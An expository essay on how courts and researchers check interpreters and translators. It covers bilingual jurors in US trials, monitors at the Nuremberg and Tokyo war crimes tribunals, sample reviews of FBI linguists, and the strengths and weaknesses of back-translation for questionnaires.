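Dorothy Kim was a juror in a federal trial over a cocaine deal in Stockton, California. Judge Tang recounts the trial in the appeal, *United States v. Perez* (1981). A government informer testified through an interpreter, Ms. Ianziti, who rendered one of his words as "bar". Kim asked whether she could put a question to Ianziti, because she had understood the word to mean a restroom. She added that an undercover man would be more likely to meet people in a restroom than in a public bar. Ianziti answered that the jurors were supposed to listen to the English and that she was a certified court interpreter. According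 to the court reporter, Kim then called her an idiot, but Kim later claimed to have said "it's an idiom".

The trial judge responded sensibly to the question itself. He told jurors who knew Spanish that if they heard something differently from the interpreter, they could raise it with him after the witness had finished. He would then decide whether it was a proper question and try to get it answered. He asked Kim what had confused her and had the prosecutor question the informer further. The informer indicated that none of the conversations had taken place in a restroom.

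Kim's objection may therefore have been mistaken. She seems to have combined what she heard with a theory about how undercover men behave, and a listener who expects a certain answer is more likely to hear it. But the informer's reply was not conclusive, because it presumably reached the court through the same interpreter. The transcript does not settle the matter either, because it spells the disputed word "La Vado", which looks like the court reporter's attempt at an unfamiliar sound, perhaps *lavabo*, a washbasin or washroom. The appeal judges could not hear what the informer had said.

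The judge dismissed Kim the next day because he believed she had formed an opinion about the events and become angry, and he feared her attitude would affect the other jurors. He did not object to her knowing Spanish. Kim accepted the dismissal, saying she had had trouble keeping her mouth shut all her life. The defendant argued on appeal that her dismissal had inhibited the remaining jurors, but Tang's court upheld it. The defendant's worry was psychologically reasonable. A juror who had seen Kim ask about a word one day and disappear the next might well have kept a later doubt to herself, since she would not necessarily know that Kim's outburst was the reason.

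### Jurors whom the prosecutor removed

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hernandez v. New York* (1991) concerned bilingual people excluded from a jury. Dionisio Hernandez had fired at a woman and her mother on a Brooklyn street, wounding the daughter and two men in a nearby restaurant. During jury selection, his lawyer objected that the prosecutor had used four peremptory challenges to exclude Latinos. These challenges let a lawyer remove potential jurors without giving a reason, but *Batson v. Kentucky* had barred prosecutors from using them to exclude people because of their race.

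Two of the four had brothers with criminal convictions, and Hernandez dropped his complaint about those two. The other two were bilingual. The prosecutor said that when he asked whether they could accept the interpreter's version as final, they looked away and answered hesitantly that they would try. His main witnesses were going to be Spanish speakers, and he feared that these two would have "an undue impact upon the jury".

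Hernandez replied that any honest bilingual person would have answered the same way, because nobody can stop understanding a language. This argument is strong, because a juror who promises without hesitation to ignore what she hears either has not thought about the question or is telling the lawyer what he wants to hear. The prosecutor's test may therefore have removed the more candid jurors.

Hernandez still lost by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, accepted that the test might exclude Latinos disproportionately, but said the Constitution forbade only intentional discrimination. The prosecutor had cited how these two people answered and behaved, as well as their Spanish. The trial judge had believed him, and Kennedy saw no clear error in that, partly because the prosecutor had volunteered his reasons and had less motive to keep Latinos off the jury when his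 civilian witnesses were Latino too. Justices O'Connor and Scalia agreed with the result on the narrower ground that a challenge is unlawful only if race is the actual reason for it, however closely the stated reason may correlate with race.

Kennedy called it "a harsh paradox" that someone could learn enough English to serve on a jury and then be disqualified for knowing another language. He warned that a policy of removing everyone who spoke a particular language might be a pretext for racial discrimination. He also suggested that Spanish-speaking jurors could discreetly tell the judge about any concerns with the translation.

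### One record or a free check

The main argument for silencing bilingual jurors is that everyone should decide the case on the same evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.12 Jury to Be Guided by English Translation/Interpretation* (2018), a model instruction for federal judges in the western states, requires jurors to disregard any meaning of the foreign words that differs from the official English. Its commentary quotes a 1995 decision on foreign-language tapes, which explains that each side can call experts on a disputed translation and question the other's. That would be of little use if "a self-styled expert" on the jury could give her own opinion during deliberations without either side knowing.

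This argument is convincing for the jury room. If one juror tells the other eleven that the witness really said "restroom", they cannot tell whether she is right. Nobody has tested her Spanish, and the lawyers cannot question her or call another expert. She may also favour one side without realising how much this affects what she hears.

The argument is much weaker against a juror who tells the judge in open court or by a note. The judge can then share the juror's doubt with both sides and ask the witness again, so everyone still ends up with the same evidence. Justice Stevens made a similar point in his dissent in *Hernandez*. He thought the court could easily meet the prosecutor's concern by telling jurors that only the official translation was evidence and instructing bilingual jurors to bring any disagreements to the judge. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction tells jurors to rely on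 the official translation but not to report disagreements, so a juror who follows it to the letter will ignore an obvious mistranslation and tell nobody.

Many juries include bilingual people who could help check the interpreter. Clasby's *Understanding Testimony* (1992) reports that 96% of Brooklyn's Hispanic residents spoke Spanish. She argued that bilingual jurors bring a valuable understanding of testimony, and that a lawyer's impression of whether a juror will defer to the interpreter is highly subjective. She preferred using a procedure based on Kennedy's suggestion over excluding bilingual jurors.

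Such a procedure would take court time. Suppose a witness gives 200 answers, the interpreter gets 10 wrong, and three bilingual jurors are listening. Each independently notices half of the errors and objects to 2% of the correct renderings. Together they would catch nearly nine errors and raise about 11 false alarms, leaving the judge with about 20 queries. At two minutes each, these would add 40 minutes to the testimony. If the jurors handed in their notes at the next break, the judge could first discard duplicates and trivial points, but the witness would have to stay until then.

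The notes would be private, so they would also spare jurors some embarrassment. Kim had to challenge a certified interpreter aloud, in front of the judge, the lawyers and the other jurors, and the interpreter answered by citing her certificate. A more timid juror would probably have said nothing. The judge should still show each note to both sides, so that they can contest a correction that might decide the case.

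In a footnote, Stevens proposed another solution that he considered even more effective. Only the interpreter would hear the witness, and would translate simultaneously so that the jury heard only English. Courts are not required to do this. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Castro-Velasquez*, a man convicted of importing marijuana complained that the jury had been able to hear the lawyers' questions in Spanish, and the judges affirmed his conviction. Stevens's arrangement would remove the prosecutor's reason for excluding bilingual jurors, but it would also prevent those jurors from noticing the interpreter's mistakes. If the lawyers could not hear the witness either, the court would have to record the original testimony, or nobody could check the interpreter, even on appeal.

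## Official monitors who correct the interpreter

A monitor has the authority to interrupt and correct the interpreter, unlike a silent bilingual listener. The Allies appointed monitors at both major war crimes trials after the Second World War. At Nuremberg, where they tried the leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, the interpreting was simultaneous and monitors had few chances to correct anything aloud. In Tokyo, where they tried 28 Japanese leaders between 1946 and 1948, it was mostly consecutive, so a monitor could speak up as soon as the interpreter had finished.

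### Lights and recordings at Nuremberg

The Nuremberg trial ran in English, French, German and Russian. Gaiba, in *Interpretation at the Nuremberg Trial*, describes three teams of twelve interpreters. Two teams took 90-minute turns in court while the third had the day off. Each team had three people working into each language, one from each of the other languages, so nobody had to interpret from another interpreter's version.

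A monitor listened for errors and for signs that an interpreter was struggling. He could flash a yellow light to make the speaker slow down or a red one to make him stop, and he could ask for a recess to replace a failing interpreter. These powers were better suited to preventing errors caused by problems such as speed and exhaustion than to correcting them, because by the time the monitor was sure that a word was wrong, the interpreter was already rendering the next sentence. André Kaminker, the French delegation's chief interpreter, had made a similar objection before the trial, arguing that speakers could check a consecutive rendering but not a simultaneous one.

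The yellow light could even cause errors, because it signaled speakers to slow down without showing them where a pause would help. A German sentence often keeps its verb until the end. According to Hans Fritzsche, one of the defendants, German lawyers and witnesses who saw the light would obligingly pause mid-sentence, leaving the interpreter waiting for the verb. He believed that essential parts of the German arguments never reached the court because of this. Fritzsche had an interest in saying so, but his point about grammar is sound.

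The German *ja* could also mislead interpreters. It means "yes", but speakers also use it to begin an answer while they think, like "well" in English. Suppose a prosecutor asked a defendant whether he had known about an order, and the defendant began with a hesitant *ja* before explaining that he had not. An interpreter who said "yes" at once would have turned the hesitation into an admission, but if she waited for the next few words, she would fall behind. A monitor might notice the mistake, but he could not make the judges forget the "yes".

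The court also recorded the proceedings. Takeda (2007), in *Sociopolitical Aspects of Interpreting at the International Military Tribunal*, notes that Nuremberg's interpreters sometimes corrected errors afterwards by checking the daily transcript against the recording. This gave the judges a better text to consult when they deliberated, but it came too late for a witness who had already answered a mistranslated question.

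The editing also makes the interpreting hard to study now. The official transcripts are polished versions of what the interpreters said, and according to Gaiba, no exact record of their words survives. Two people who worked at the trial remembered interpreters who refused to repeat the witnesses' filthy language and cleaned it up, but historians cannot count such changes.

Hermann Göring understood English well and took advantage of the interpreting. The American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, complained that Göring heard each question in English and prepared his answer while the interpreter was still putting the question into German. Göring would also object that the German was inaudible or inadequate, which forced Jackson to repeat a long question. At other times he said the German was inadequate but that he could answer anyway. A monitor who thought the German was good could hardly prove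 that Göring had understood it.

Göring's best-known success was over a document that Jackson produced to show that Germany had planned in 1935 to free the Rhineland, the border region where the peace treaty barred German troops. Göring replied that the document's phrase *Freimachung des Rheins* meant clearing the river Rhine, and Jackson withdrew the document. The English translation had read "liberation of the Rhine", and Léon Dostert, who ran the translation division, defended "liberation" as acceptable. Jackson or someone on his staff had confused the Rhine with the Rhineland before the session began, so a monitor in the courtroom could not have prevented the mistake.

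Göring also complained about German documents that the prosecution had translated into English and the interpreters then had to translate back into German. He had the original but the interpreter did not, so he could point out every difference and claim that the interpreter was making his words sound more incriminating. Giving the interpreter a copy of the original would have removed much of this advantage.

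### How the Tokyo tribunal ranked its linguists

The Tokyo tribunal hired Japanese citizens to interpret, appointed Japanese Americans to monitor them, and had a white American officer settle disputes. Takeda argues that this hierarchy reflected how much the Americans who ran the trial trusted each group.

In October 1945, when an American military court in Manila was about to try General Yamashita, the three officers whom the army had appointed to interpret refused to take the oath because their spoken Japanese was not good enough. Japanese American soldiers replaced them. One later admitted that he had learned only military Japanese and constantly had to consult dictionaries. The court eventually let Yamashita's personal interpreter, a Harvard-educated prisoner of war, whisper the proceedings to the general in Japanese, but not interpret the general's testimony into English.

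In Tokyo, the tribunal therefore recruited Japanese people who could do the job. Their former superiors were among the defendants and could be sentenced to death. Several of the recruits were foreign ministry officials, and the defendants included three former foreign ministers. Masakazu Shimada had served in the Japanese army. Hideki Masaki's father was a general whom the Americans had arrested as a suspected war criminal. The father testified for the defence, though the tribunal did not assign his son to interpret for him.

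The four monitors were American-born sons of Japanese immigrants and had spent part of their youth in Japan. Three of them had been in American internment camps during the war. The army needed their Japanese language skills but suspected people with this background of sympathising with Japan. Placing a white officer above the monitors may have helped keep them in check, and it showed the public that the Americans were in charge.

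Takeda found no document that states these motives, so she infers them from the linguists' backgrounds and from interviews with two surviving interpreters. One of them, Takashi Oka, said that the monitoring "was a political matter" and that the tribunal didn't fully trust the Japanese interpreters. Watanabe, in *Interpretation at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal*, places more emphasis on the shortage of qualified non-Japanese interpreters and concludes that the monitors helped give the defendants a fair trial. The two accounts are compatible, because a tribunal that appoints a monitor out of distrust can still benefit when he corrects an honest mistake.

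However, the ranking did little to improve accuracy. David Itami, the leading monitor, had fifteen years of schooling in Japan, but his colleagues Sho Onodera and Lanny Miyamoto had only seven and five. The first arbiter, Major Lardner Moore, was a missionary's son born in Osaka and spoke fluent Japanese. His successor from September 1947, Captain Edward Kraft, had studied elementary Japanese for a year at an army school. Shimada claimed that the interpreters were much more competent than the monitors, except for Itami. He was judging his own supervisors, but some of their corrections support his claim.

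### Monitoring Tojo's testimony

Hideki Tojo, Japan's prime minister for much of the war, testified in nine half-day sessions between 30 December 1947 and 7 January 1948. By then the trial was in its twentieth month, and the tribunal assigned mainly its most experienced interpreters, so this testimony probably shows the system near its best. Watanabe counted the interventions in the English and Japanese transcripts.

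| Tojo's testimony | Into Japanese | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances interpreted | 1,178 | 845 |
| Monitors' recorded interjections | 161 | 35 |
| – to correct errors | 60 | 11 |
| – to improve the wording | 81 | 6 |
| – to explain, confirm or give instructions | 18 | 18 |
| – mistaken | 2 | 0 |
| Interpreters' own recorded interventions | 11 | 53 |
| Errors the monitors failed to correct | 34 | 27 |

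The monitors spoke up after nearly 14% of the renderings into Japanese but only 4% of those into English. Takeda (2008), in *Interpreting at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal*, suggests that they understood English better than Japanese and so noticed more when the original was in English. They may also have held back in English because the judges could hear both versions and had little patience with trivial differences.

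The transcripts also exaggerate the gap, because they leave out what the monitors whispered to the interpreters. Takeda compared them with the surviving film sound, which covers only about a fifth of Tojo's testimony. Interpreters working into English often seemed to correct themselves, but in every case she could hear, the monitor had whispered to them first. Of the 53 interventions by interpreters in English, about 43 corrected errors.

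The monitors corrected 60 errors aloud and missed 34 when the interpreting was into Japanese, a rate of 64%. Into English, they corrected 11 aloud and missed 27, a rate of 29%. The English rate rises to 67% if the monitors' whispers prompted all 43 of the interpreters' own corrections. The true rates may be lower in both directions, since Watanabe could count only the errors she found in the transcripts.

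Takeda's stricter classification gives 51 error corrections, or five or six a session out of about 225 utterances, compared with Watanabe's 71. Many of her 51 would have made no difference to the trial. For example, when the interpreter left out Keenan's remark that a question was "a sheer waste of time", Miyamoto supplied it, although Tojo did not have to reply.

A correction on the afternoon of 2 January mattered more. Joseph Keenan, the chief prosecutor, put it to Tojo that the Emperor had thought a procedure very strange and had told his adviser Kido so. The interpreter instead asked whether the Emperor and Kido had both thought it strange. Before Tojo replied, Itami gave the question again, making clear that the Emperor had said this to Kido. Without the correction, Tojo might have answered a question about Kido's opinion, and the judges would have taken it as an answer about what the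 Emperor had said.

That morning, Miyamoto had corrected a rendering that was already acceptable. Keenan suggested that an earlier cabinet had failed to take advantage of "the turn of events" in the European war to expand Japan's power, and the interpreter rendered the phrase as developments in Europe. Miyamoto changed it to "turning point" and garbled the rest, so that the cabinet seemed both to have used the turning point and to have missed its opportunity. Tojo only called the view one-sided, and the examination continued.

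Later in the session, Miyamoto made the same change again, and this time the interpreter corrected him, the only time an interpreter openly did so during Tojo's testimony. Shimada compared the interpreter to a racehorse and the monitor to a jockey, because the horse cannot tell the jockey he is going the wrong way. The tribunal therefore seldom heard an interpreter's answer to a monitor's objection.

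Miyamoto also missed errors. Keenan introduced a figure for Japanese losses, 109,250 killed, as "not as all unimportant", according to the transcript. The interpreter said that it was not important and gave the number as 19,250. Miyamoto corrected neither mistake, but a prosecutor who knew Japanese was listening and alerted Keenan to the first.

Many of the monitors' interjections were unnecessary or nearly so. In Takeda's table, the monitors rephrased renderings that seemed free of error 85 times and corrected 51 errors. Itami made about 6 of these unneeded rephrasings a session, Onodera 8.5 and Miyamoto 15. This pattern suggests that Miyamoto, whose Japanese was the weakest, was the least able to recognise an acceptable alternative, though he monitored only two of the nine sessions. Takeda adds that he may have wanted to prove he was doing his job.

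Watanabe judges these changes more kindly, as efforts to make the questions easier for Tojo to understand. Some probably did help. When Keenan said that Japan could have mended a treaty by "sticking a pin in now and then", the interpreter translated "pin" literally, and Onodera explained that the phrase meant making improvements when necessary.

But a monitor's explanation could also change the testimony. Keenan asked Tojo about advocating peace terms with China while a huge Japanese army occupied much of the country. Onodera, the monitor, tried to make the question clearer by adding that the situation was contradictory. Keenan had not used that word, but Tojo responded to it, saying that the situation was not contradictory at all.

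Nobody in authority could easily have noticed this, because the monitors made most of their interjections in Japanese, which neither Kraft nor the head of the language section understood well. On 6 January, Itami told Tojo not to misunderstand one of Keenan's questions and explained what it meant. Takeda considers this almost advice to the witness. She thinks the monitors felt free to help him because their superiors could not follow what they said. However, she found that the monitors had behaved in much the same way in sessions from September 1947, when Moore, who was fluent in Japanese, was still arbiter. Either Moore did not mind, or monitors explained things to witnesses out of habit.

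### Rulings that came late or not at all

When a party disputed a translation or rendering, Sir William Webb, the tribunal's president, referred it to the Language Arbitration Board. The board had one member from the prosecution, one from the defence and an arbiter appointed by the tribunal. Moore said that, as arbiter, he let the other two agree on a ruling and only announced it. This was sensible because the two members represented opposing sides. According to Moore, Kraft took more part in the deliberations when he was arbiter and had ideas of his own.

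By May 1948 the board had made 433 corrections. Some were useful because someone had identified the exact word in dispute. In the English translation of Kido's diary, a war minister "secretly" recommended Tojo to the Emperor as the next war minister, which suggested a conspiracy. Itami pointed out that the Japanese word was *naiso*, a term from the imperial court, and Kraft announced that it meant "informal recommendation". Tojo said that this did not quite hit the nail on the head but was much better.

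Kraft did worse with *taian*, a word in a telegram about Japan's negotiations with the United States before the attack on Pearl Harbor. American intelligence had intercepted the telegram and translated the word as "counterproposal", which became *hantai teian* when it was put back into Japanese in court. Tojo objected that this was too strong. Kraft apparently thought that *hantai teian* was the original wording, a mistake that an arbiter who could read the telegram would not have made. He ruled that it meant "counterproposal", then changed his ruling to "opposing proposal". Itami explained that *taian* meant a proposal made in answer to another one, but the court moved on without settling the matter.

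An arbiter fluent in one language could still be unreliable in another. In August 1946, Pu-Yi, the former ruler of Japan's puppet state in Manchuria, testified in Chinese. Moore, who did not know Chinese, ruled on an unclear answer. When the chief prosecutor questioned his competence, Moore told the court that "orientals" dodge the issue when pressed. Webb made him withdraw the remark.

Even a correct ruling could come too late. On 28 August 1946, the defence lawyer Alfred Brooks challenged the English translations of two exhibits. The board corrected one the next morning, changing "light confinement" to "protective restraint". The other exhibit described an attempt to "abduct" Pu-Yi's wife, but Brooks said the Japanese verb *tsuredasu* meant only "take away". Webb thought the difference insubstantial but agreed to have it noted. The formal correction did not enter the record until 26 December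 1947, so for 16 months after the challenge the record contained an accusation of kidnapping that the original did not support.

The judges rejected another correction altogether. During their deliberations, the Dutch judge, B. V. A. Röling, noticed that a document did not fit the course of events and had the official translators look at it again. The corrected version made sense, and Röling proposed using it. His colleagues refused, saying that the wrong translation was the evidence before them and that replacing it would mean reopening the hearing. Röling considered this "utter nonsense", especially since the Japanese had used the original text all along.

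Takeda identifies the error as a mistranslation of a title held by Koki Hirota, a former prime minister. He had been a "Cabinet Councillor", but the translation called him a "Supreme War Councillor", and the mistake remained in the judgment. Hirota was the only civilian the tribunal sentenced to death. Röling said the error might have had some influence on the sentence, but he did not know whether the majority had relied on it.

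The other judges' concern was reasonable, because both sides should be able to argue about the evidence that decides a case. A short hearing would have allowed this, and it was a small burden when a man's life was at stake. Röling also explained that such errors survived for so long because the prosecution's staff made the first translations, and the board examined one only if the defence objected to it.

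### The cost of monitoring

The Tokyo trial took two and a half years, compared with a little over ten months at Nuremberg. According to the Tokyo judgment, the need to translate every word between English and Japanese at least doubled the length of the proceedings. A member of the prosecution thought the examination of witnesses went at one-fifth of the normal speed.

Consecutive interpreting would have doubled the length of testimony even without a monitor. Nobody measured the time that corrections and disputes added, but the counts allow a rough estimate. The monitors' 196 recorded interjections average about 22 per half-day session. At 15 seconds each, they would have taken five to six minutes of a session. If the court spent an average of two minutes on each of the board's 433 corrections, they took about 14 hours over the whole trial. Some disputes took much longer, but the total was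 probably small compared with the delay from consecutive interpreting. The board also saved time by deliberating outside the courtroom.

Some of the longest arguments were about which languages to allow. The court lost two days over the French prosecutor's wish to speak French, and an afternoon over Russian. Much of the delay came after the hearings. Closing arguments ended in April 1948, but the judges did not begin reading their judgment until November. Thirty-five translators needed nearly three months to put its 300,000 words into Japanese.

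A monitor can do little about omissions that the judge has ordered. At first, Webb tried to save time by having the interpreters summarise. The defence protested that the tribunal's charter entitled the accused to full interpreting, and in mid-May 1946 Webb agreed to let the interpreters work sentence by sentence. In July he still complained that rendering every word served propaganda rather than justice.

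Monitors also cost far more than the interpreters they checked. Takeda estimates that a monitor earned about $470 a month. An interpreter from the Japanese foreign ministry received 1,800 yen, then worth about $5, plus 100 yen a day, which was still good pay by local standards.

### Checking recordings at later tribunals

The United Nations tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, set up in the 1990s, and the International Criminal Court went back to simultaneous interpreting and rely heavily on recordings to check it. A lawyer who doubts a rendering can object at once, or ask the court's language staff to listen to the original again and correct the transcript if necessary. The staff can replay a mumbled word as often as they like, which a monitor in Tokyo could not do while a witness waited, but the correction may come only after the witness has gone home.

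A recording also cannot settle what a word meant to the people who used it. In the Rwanda tribunal's first judgment, against the mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu in 1998, the judges discussed how difficult it was to interpret from Kinyarwanda into French and English. They relied on a linguist, Mathias Ruzindana, to explain terms such as *inyenzi*, literally "cockroach", which extremists used for Tutsi. Ruzindana appeared as an expert witness, so the lawyers could question his explanations, whereas Kraft simply announced his rulings.

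### Reviewing a sample of the work

A monitor has to be present whenever the interpreter works, which is impractical for an organisation with thousands of hours of recordings. Such an organisation can instead review a sample of each linguist's work. The FBI, for example, employs linguists to listen to intercepted conversations and translate or summarise the important ones. Its standards called for reviews of newly hired linguists' work and annual reviews of the others. A July 2004 audit by the US Justice Department's Inspector General found that the FBI was not fully complying with either requirement.

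The same audit found a large backlog of recordings that nobody had reviewed. This may help explain the missing checks, because a linguist who is checking a colleague's translation isn't reducing the backlog. But a manager who skips the checks to get through more recordings doesn't know how many of the new translations are wrong.

A reviewer who checks a small sample is much more likely to catch a careless linguist than a dishonest one. Suppose the reviewer checks 20 random translations. If the linguist makes a serious error in 5% of all translations, the reviewer has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If the linguist is accurate except for deliberately falsifying one translation in 200, the chance of seeing a falsification is less than 10%. Even with a sample of 200, the reviewer would miss the falsifications more than a third of the time.

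The reviewer also has to sample from all the recordings, including those nobody translated. Otherwise a linguist who wants to protect someone can mark a conversation as unimportant so that it isn't translated, and the reviewer will find nothing wrong with the translations.

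## Back-translation

Back-translation lets a manager who knows only one language judge a linguist's work partly for himself. In an ordinary review, he needs a reviewer who knows both languages and has to take the reviewer's word for the result. Researchers use back-translation mainly on questionnaires. If Ukrainian patients report less pain than British ones, the researchers want to be sure that the difference isn't just due to the wording of the question.

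### How the check works

Suppose an English hospital has a questionnaire for its Ukrainian patients. One translator translates it into Ukrainian. A second translator, who has not seen the English original, translates the Ukrainian back into English. A researcher at the hospital lists the differences between the two English texts, and someone who knows Ukrainian decides whether to revise the translation.

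If the second translator could see the English original, she would be tempted to reuse its wording wherever the Ukrainian allowed it, and the two English texts would match more closely than they should. Keeping the original from her also makes it hard to hide a deliberate distortion. If the first translator has turned "you may refuse to answer" into "you must answer", she will write "you must answer" too, and she could not cover for him unless he sent her the original.

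Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg (1998), in *Questionnaires in translation*, explain that back-translation appeals to researchers who need to know how good a translation is but cannot read it. They can compare the back-translation with the original themselves, in their own language. Tyupa (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, cites reviews in which 38 of 47 nursing studies and 34 of 45 international marketing surveys used back-translation. It is still commonly recommended, according to *Translation and interpreting services must be considered across the lifecycle*, a paper on clinical trials.

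The researcher can see only that the two English texts differ, and the second translator may have caused the difference. Suppose each translator independently mistranslates 5% of the questions. In a questionnaire of 200 questions, the first translator gets 10 wrong, and the second gets about 10 of the other 190 wrong. The researcher finds up to 20 discrepancies, and about half of them are false alarms. Two interpreters who disagree present the same difficulty, except that here the principal doesn't see the version he is trying to judge.

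Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg compare back-translation to a primitive metal detector, which misses a good deal and cannot identify what it finds. The researcher also cannot repair the Ukrainian himself, so he still has to rely on somebody who knows both languages, which he had hoped to avoid.

### Brislin's bilinguals in Guam

Researchers most often cite the psychologist Richard Brislin for the method. Brislin (1970) had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays on three subjects at two levels of difficulty. Translation quality depended on the subject, the difficulty and the language, and a subject that was hard in one language was not necessarily hard in another.

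He used five criteria to judge whether two versions were equivalent. Some were based on comparing the meaning of the texts, and others on predicting whether people would respond to both versions in the same way. He concluded that one could predict the quality of a translation, and show that it worked like the original by studying how people responded to each.

Brislin gave both language versions to people and studied their responses. Many of his followers have used a less demanding test, comparing two English texts, which takes much less work. His experiment varied the texts and languages but not the method of checking, so it could not show that back-translation works better than having a bilingual colleague read the translation. Brislin later warned against using back-translation uncritically.

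### A bad translation that comes back clean

The German phrase *Das Leben in vollen Zügen geniessen* means to enjoy life to the full. *Zügen* here means draughts, as in drinking deeply, but it also means trains, so a careless translator may write "enjoy life in full trains". A second translator who puts this literally back into German gets *in vollen Zügen*, exactly as in the original. The German client sees a perfect match and prints the incorrect English.

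Reversing the first translator's step restores the original wording even if that step made no sense. The second translator need not have made the same mistake. She may well have noticed that the English was absurd, but if her job is only to translate it, she has no way to report the problem.

Less comical errors can survive in the same way. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg give the example of a question about nationality. If the word "nationality" also appears in the back-translation, the researcher assumes that the translated question has the same meaning. But the word overlaps differently with citizenship, ethnic group and religion in different countries. In 1997, Russians were debating the disappearance of the "nationality" entry from their new passports. Russian Jews reportedly welcomed the change, which did not affect their citizenship. Respondents in Moscow and Manchester could therefore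 both answer truthfully but understand the question differently.

Back-translation into English also hides distinctions that other languages make. A questionnaire in French or German must address the reader formally or informally, and a translator who chooses the wrong form may offend elderly patients. Dept points out in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that both forms come back into English as "you". He co-founded a translation company, so he has a commercial interest in more elaborate checks, but anyone who knows some French can confirm the example.

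### Why back-translators must keep the mistakes

Translators normally improve a clumsy text because their clients want something readable. In a back-translation, this habit hides the errors that the client is paying to find. *Don't fix bad translations* (Bundgaard and Nisbeth Brøgger, 2018) describes a case from one author's own work as a translator. She was asked to put a Danish patient questionnaire into English, but nobody told her that it was a back-translation. The Danish contained a mistake equivalent to "whether the information was credibility". If she had not done such jobs before, she would have corrected the mistake in her English, and Danish patients would have received the faulty version.

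Bundgaard and Nisbeth Brøgger studied 18 discussions of medical back-translation on two websites for translators, written between 2003 and 2016. In a poll on one of the sites, half of 1,301 translators said they had been asked to do a back-translation. Many contributors thought a back-translation should be literal, even word for word. But one described turning barely comprehensible Spanish into good English and adding a note that the Spanish was bad. Another replied that the English should have been just as hard to understand. The note is probably enough if the client reads it, but a client who only compares the back-translation with the English original will see nothing wrong.

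A literal back-translation can lead a researcher to object to a good translation. If a translator renders "it's raining cats and dogs" as the French idiom *il pleut des cordes*, the literal back-translation is "it's raining ropes." A freer one restores "cats and dogs", but a back-translator who takes that freedom may also restore meanings that the French has lost. Literal back-translations therefore expose more errors but also raise more false alarms.

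Advice differs on whether a back-translation should be literal or free. The World Health Organization tells back-translators to aim for the same concepts rather than the same words. The company that supplied Tyupa's material asked for literal versions of general items, such as instructions, and freer versions of questions about feelings. The company's approach seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the translator also notes wherever she has smoothed the wording.

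Some clients try to make the check more objective by hiding its purpose from the second translator. In the standard procedure, as Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg describe it, the second translator does not know that there is an original. One contributor to the forums asked an agency whether a job was a back-translation and was told only to translate it as well as he could, so he polished the text as he would any other. It is better to withhold the original but tell the translator that the job is a back-translation.

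Other clients misunderstand the result. Two contributors said clients had asked them to change a back-translation until its wording matched the original, and both refused. If they had agreed, the clients would have had a certificate of accuracy for a translation that nobody had corrected.

Back-translation can also make the first translation worse. One contributor noticed that colleagues who expected a back-translation translated literally, even when the result sounded unnatural or meant nothing, because literal wording is more likely to come back unchanged.

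### A good translation that comes back looking wrong

Tyupa studied 37 health questionnaires that a British company had arranged to have translated into Ukrainian for drug trials. One question was about how "bothered" patients had been by various things in the past two weeks. One back-translator wrote "worried" and the other "concerned", so the reviewer questioned the Ukrainian translation. The reviewer and the Ukrainian translator eventually agreed that it was accurate.

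They had more trouble with "Have you felt very restless?", which came back once as "significant anxiety" and once as "very concerned". The reviewer asked for a closer synonym, but the translator insisted that his word was right. Tyupa suggests that they may not have disagreed. Both probably thought "anxiety" a poor match for "restless", but the back-translator had chosen "anxiety", so the reviewer was blaming the wrong person. He recommends that the reviewer explain what she understands by the original word, such as what behaviour she would call restless, and ask the translator to do the same.

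The questionnaires contained 1,321 items, each a question, an instruction or a possible answer. The reviewers discussed 43% of the items (about 570) with the translator and changed 10% of all items, so about 440 of the discussed items, or roughly three in four, stayed the same. If each discussion took five minutes, the discussions would have taken 47 hours, including 36 hours on items that didn't change.

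These figures are an imperfect measure of false alarms, because some queries may have been requests for an explanation and some changes may have replaced one good word with another. But 10% is a substantial number of revisions for texts that had already been translated twice independently and reconciled. In one of the revised items, "productive" had come back as "efficiently" and "effectively", and both the reviewer and the translator decided that the Ukrainian was too far from the English. Nobody counted the errors that back-translation missed, which would have required a separate reading of the Ukrainian in Tyupa's corpus.

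### The same texts, different problems

Dorothée Behr made such a comparison in *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), using the records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. The survey's organisers had compared its questions with back-translations and noted apparent flaws. Behr had additional people compare the same texts, and they did not consistently find the same flaws. She then compared the results with checks by native speakers who read the translations themselves. Back-translation had uncovered some real problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

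Three of her examples appear in Behr and Hanke (2019), *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, with some of the German. In the first, the English survey listed "campaigning" as an activity of charities. The translator used *Wahlkampf*, which came back as "election campaigning" and exposed the error. In the second, the translator used *depressiv* in the statement "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German word suggests an illness more strongly than "depressed" does in everyday English, but the back-translation, "low and depressed", looks fine. In the third, the translation of "a club, society or an association" was acceptable, but it came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looks like a change of meaning.

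The disagreement between the people comparing the texts is more surprising than the missed errors. This step required no foreign language and seems the most objective part of the procedure, yet the result depended on who did it. One reader may think "low" is close enough to "downhearted" while another queries it. A principal could have several people compare the texts and combine their lists. This would find more errors but also produce more false alarms, and it would still miss any error that left no trace in the back-translation.

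Ozolins, Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, found another weakness when they examined back-translation in an Australian study of cancer patients who did not speak English. Good translations depended on the translators and researchers understanding what each question was for, and on someone noticing ambiguities in the English. One of Tyupa's questionnaires had the heading "patient assessment", which could mean an assessment by the patient or of the patient, and the Ukrainian translator had to choose. A back-translation can reveal which meaning he chose, but somebody who knows the purpose of the questionnaire has to judge whether it was the right one. Ozolins and colleagues also complain that researchers often don't explain in published studies how they carried out back-translation, so readers cannot judge its value.

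### Team review

The main alternative is to have a group of people read the translation itself. *Translation* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of guidelines for international surveys, recommends that two translators first work separately, then meet a reviewer to compare their versions and discuss which wording is better. An adjudicator, who may also be the reviewer, decides when the text is ready for testing on members of the public, and the team records its decisions.

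The translators first work separately and then confer, combining the two procedures in the story of the Septuagint. Any English speaker on the team would question "in full trains". Discussing the questions aloud also helps the team notice words that people write but would not say.

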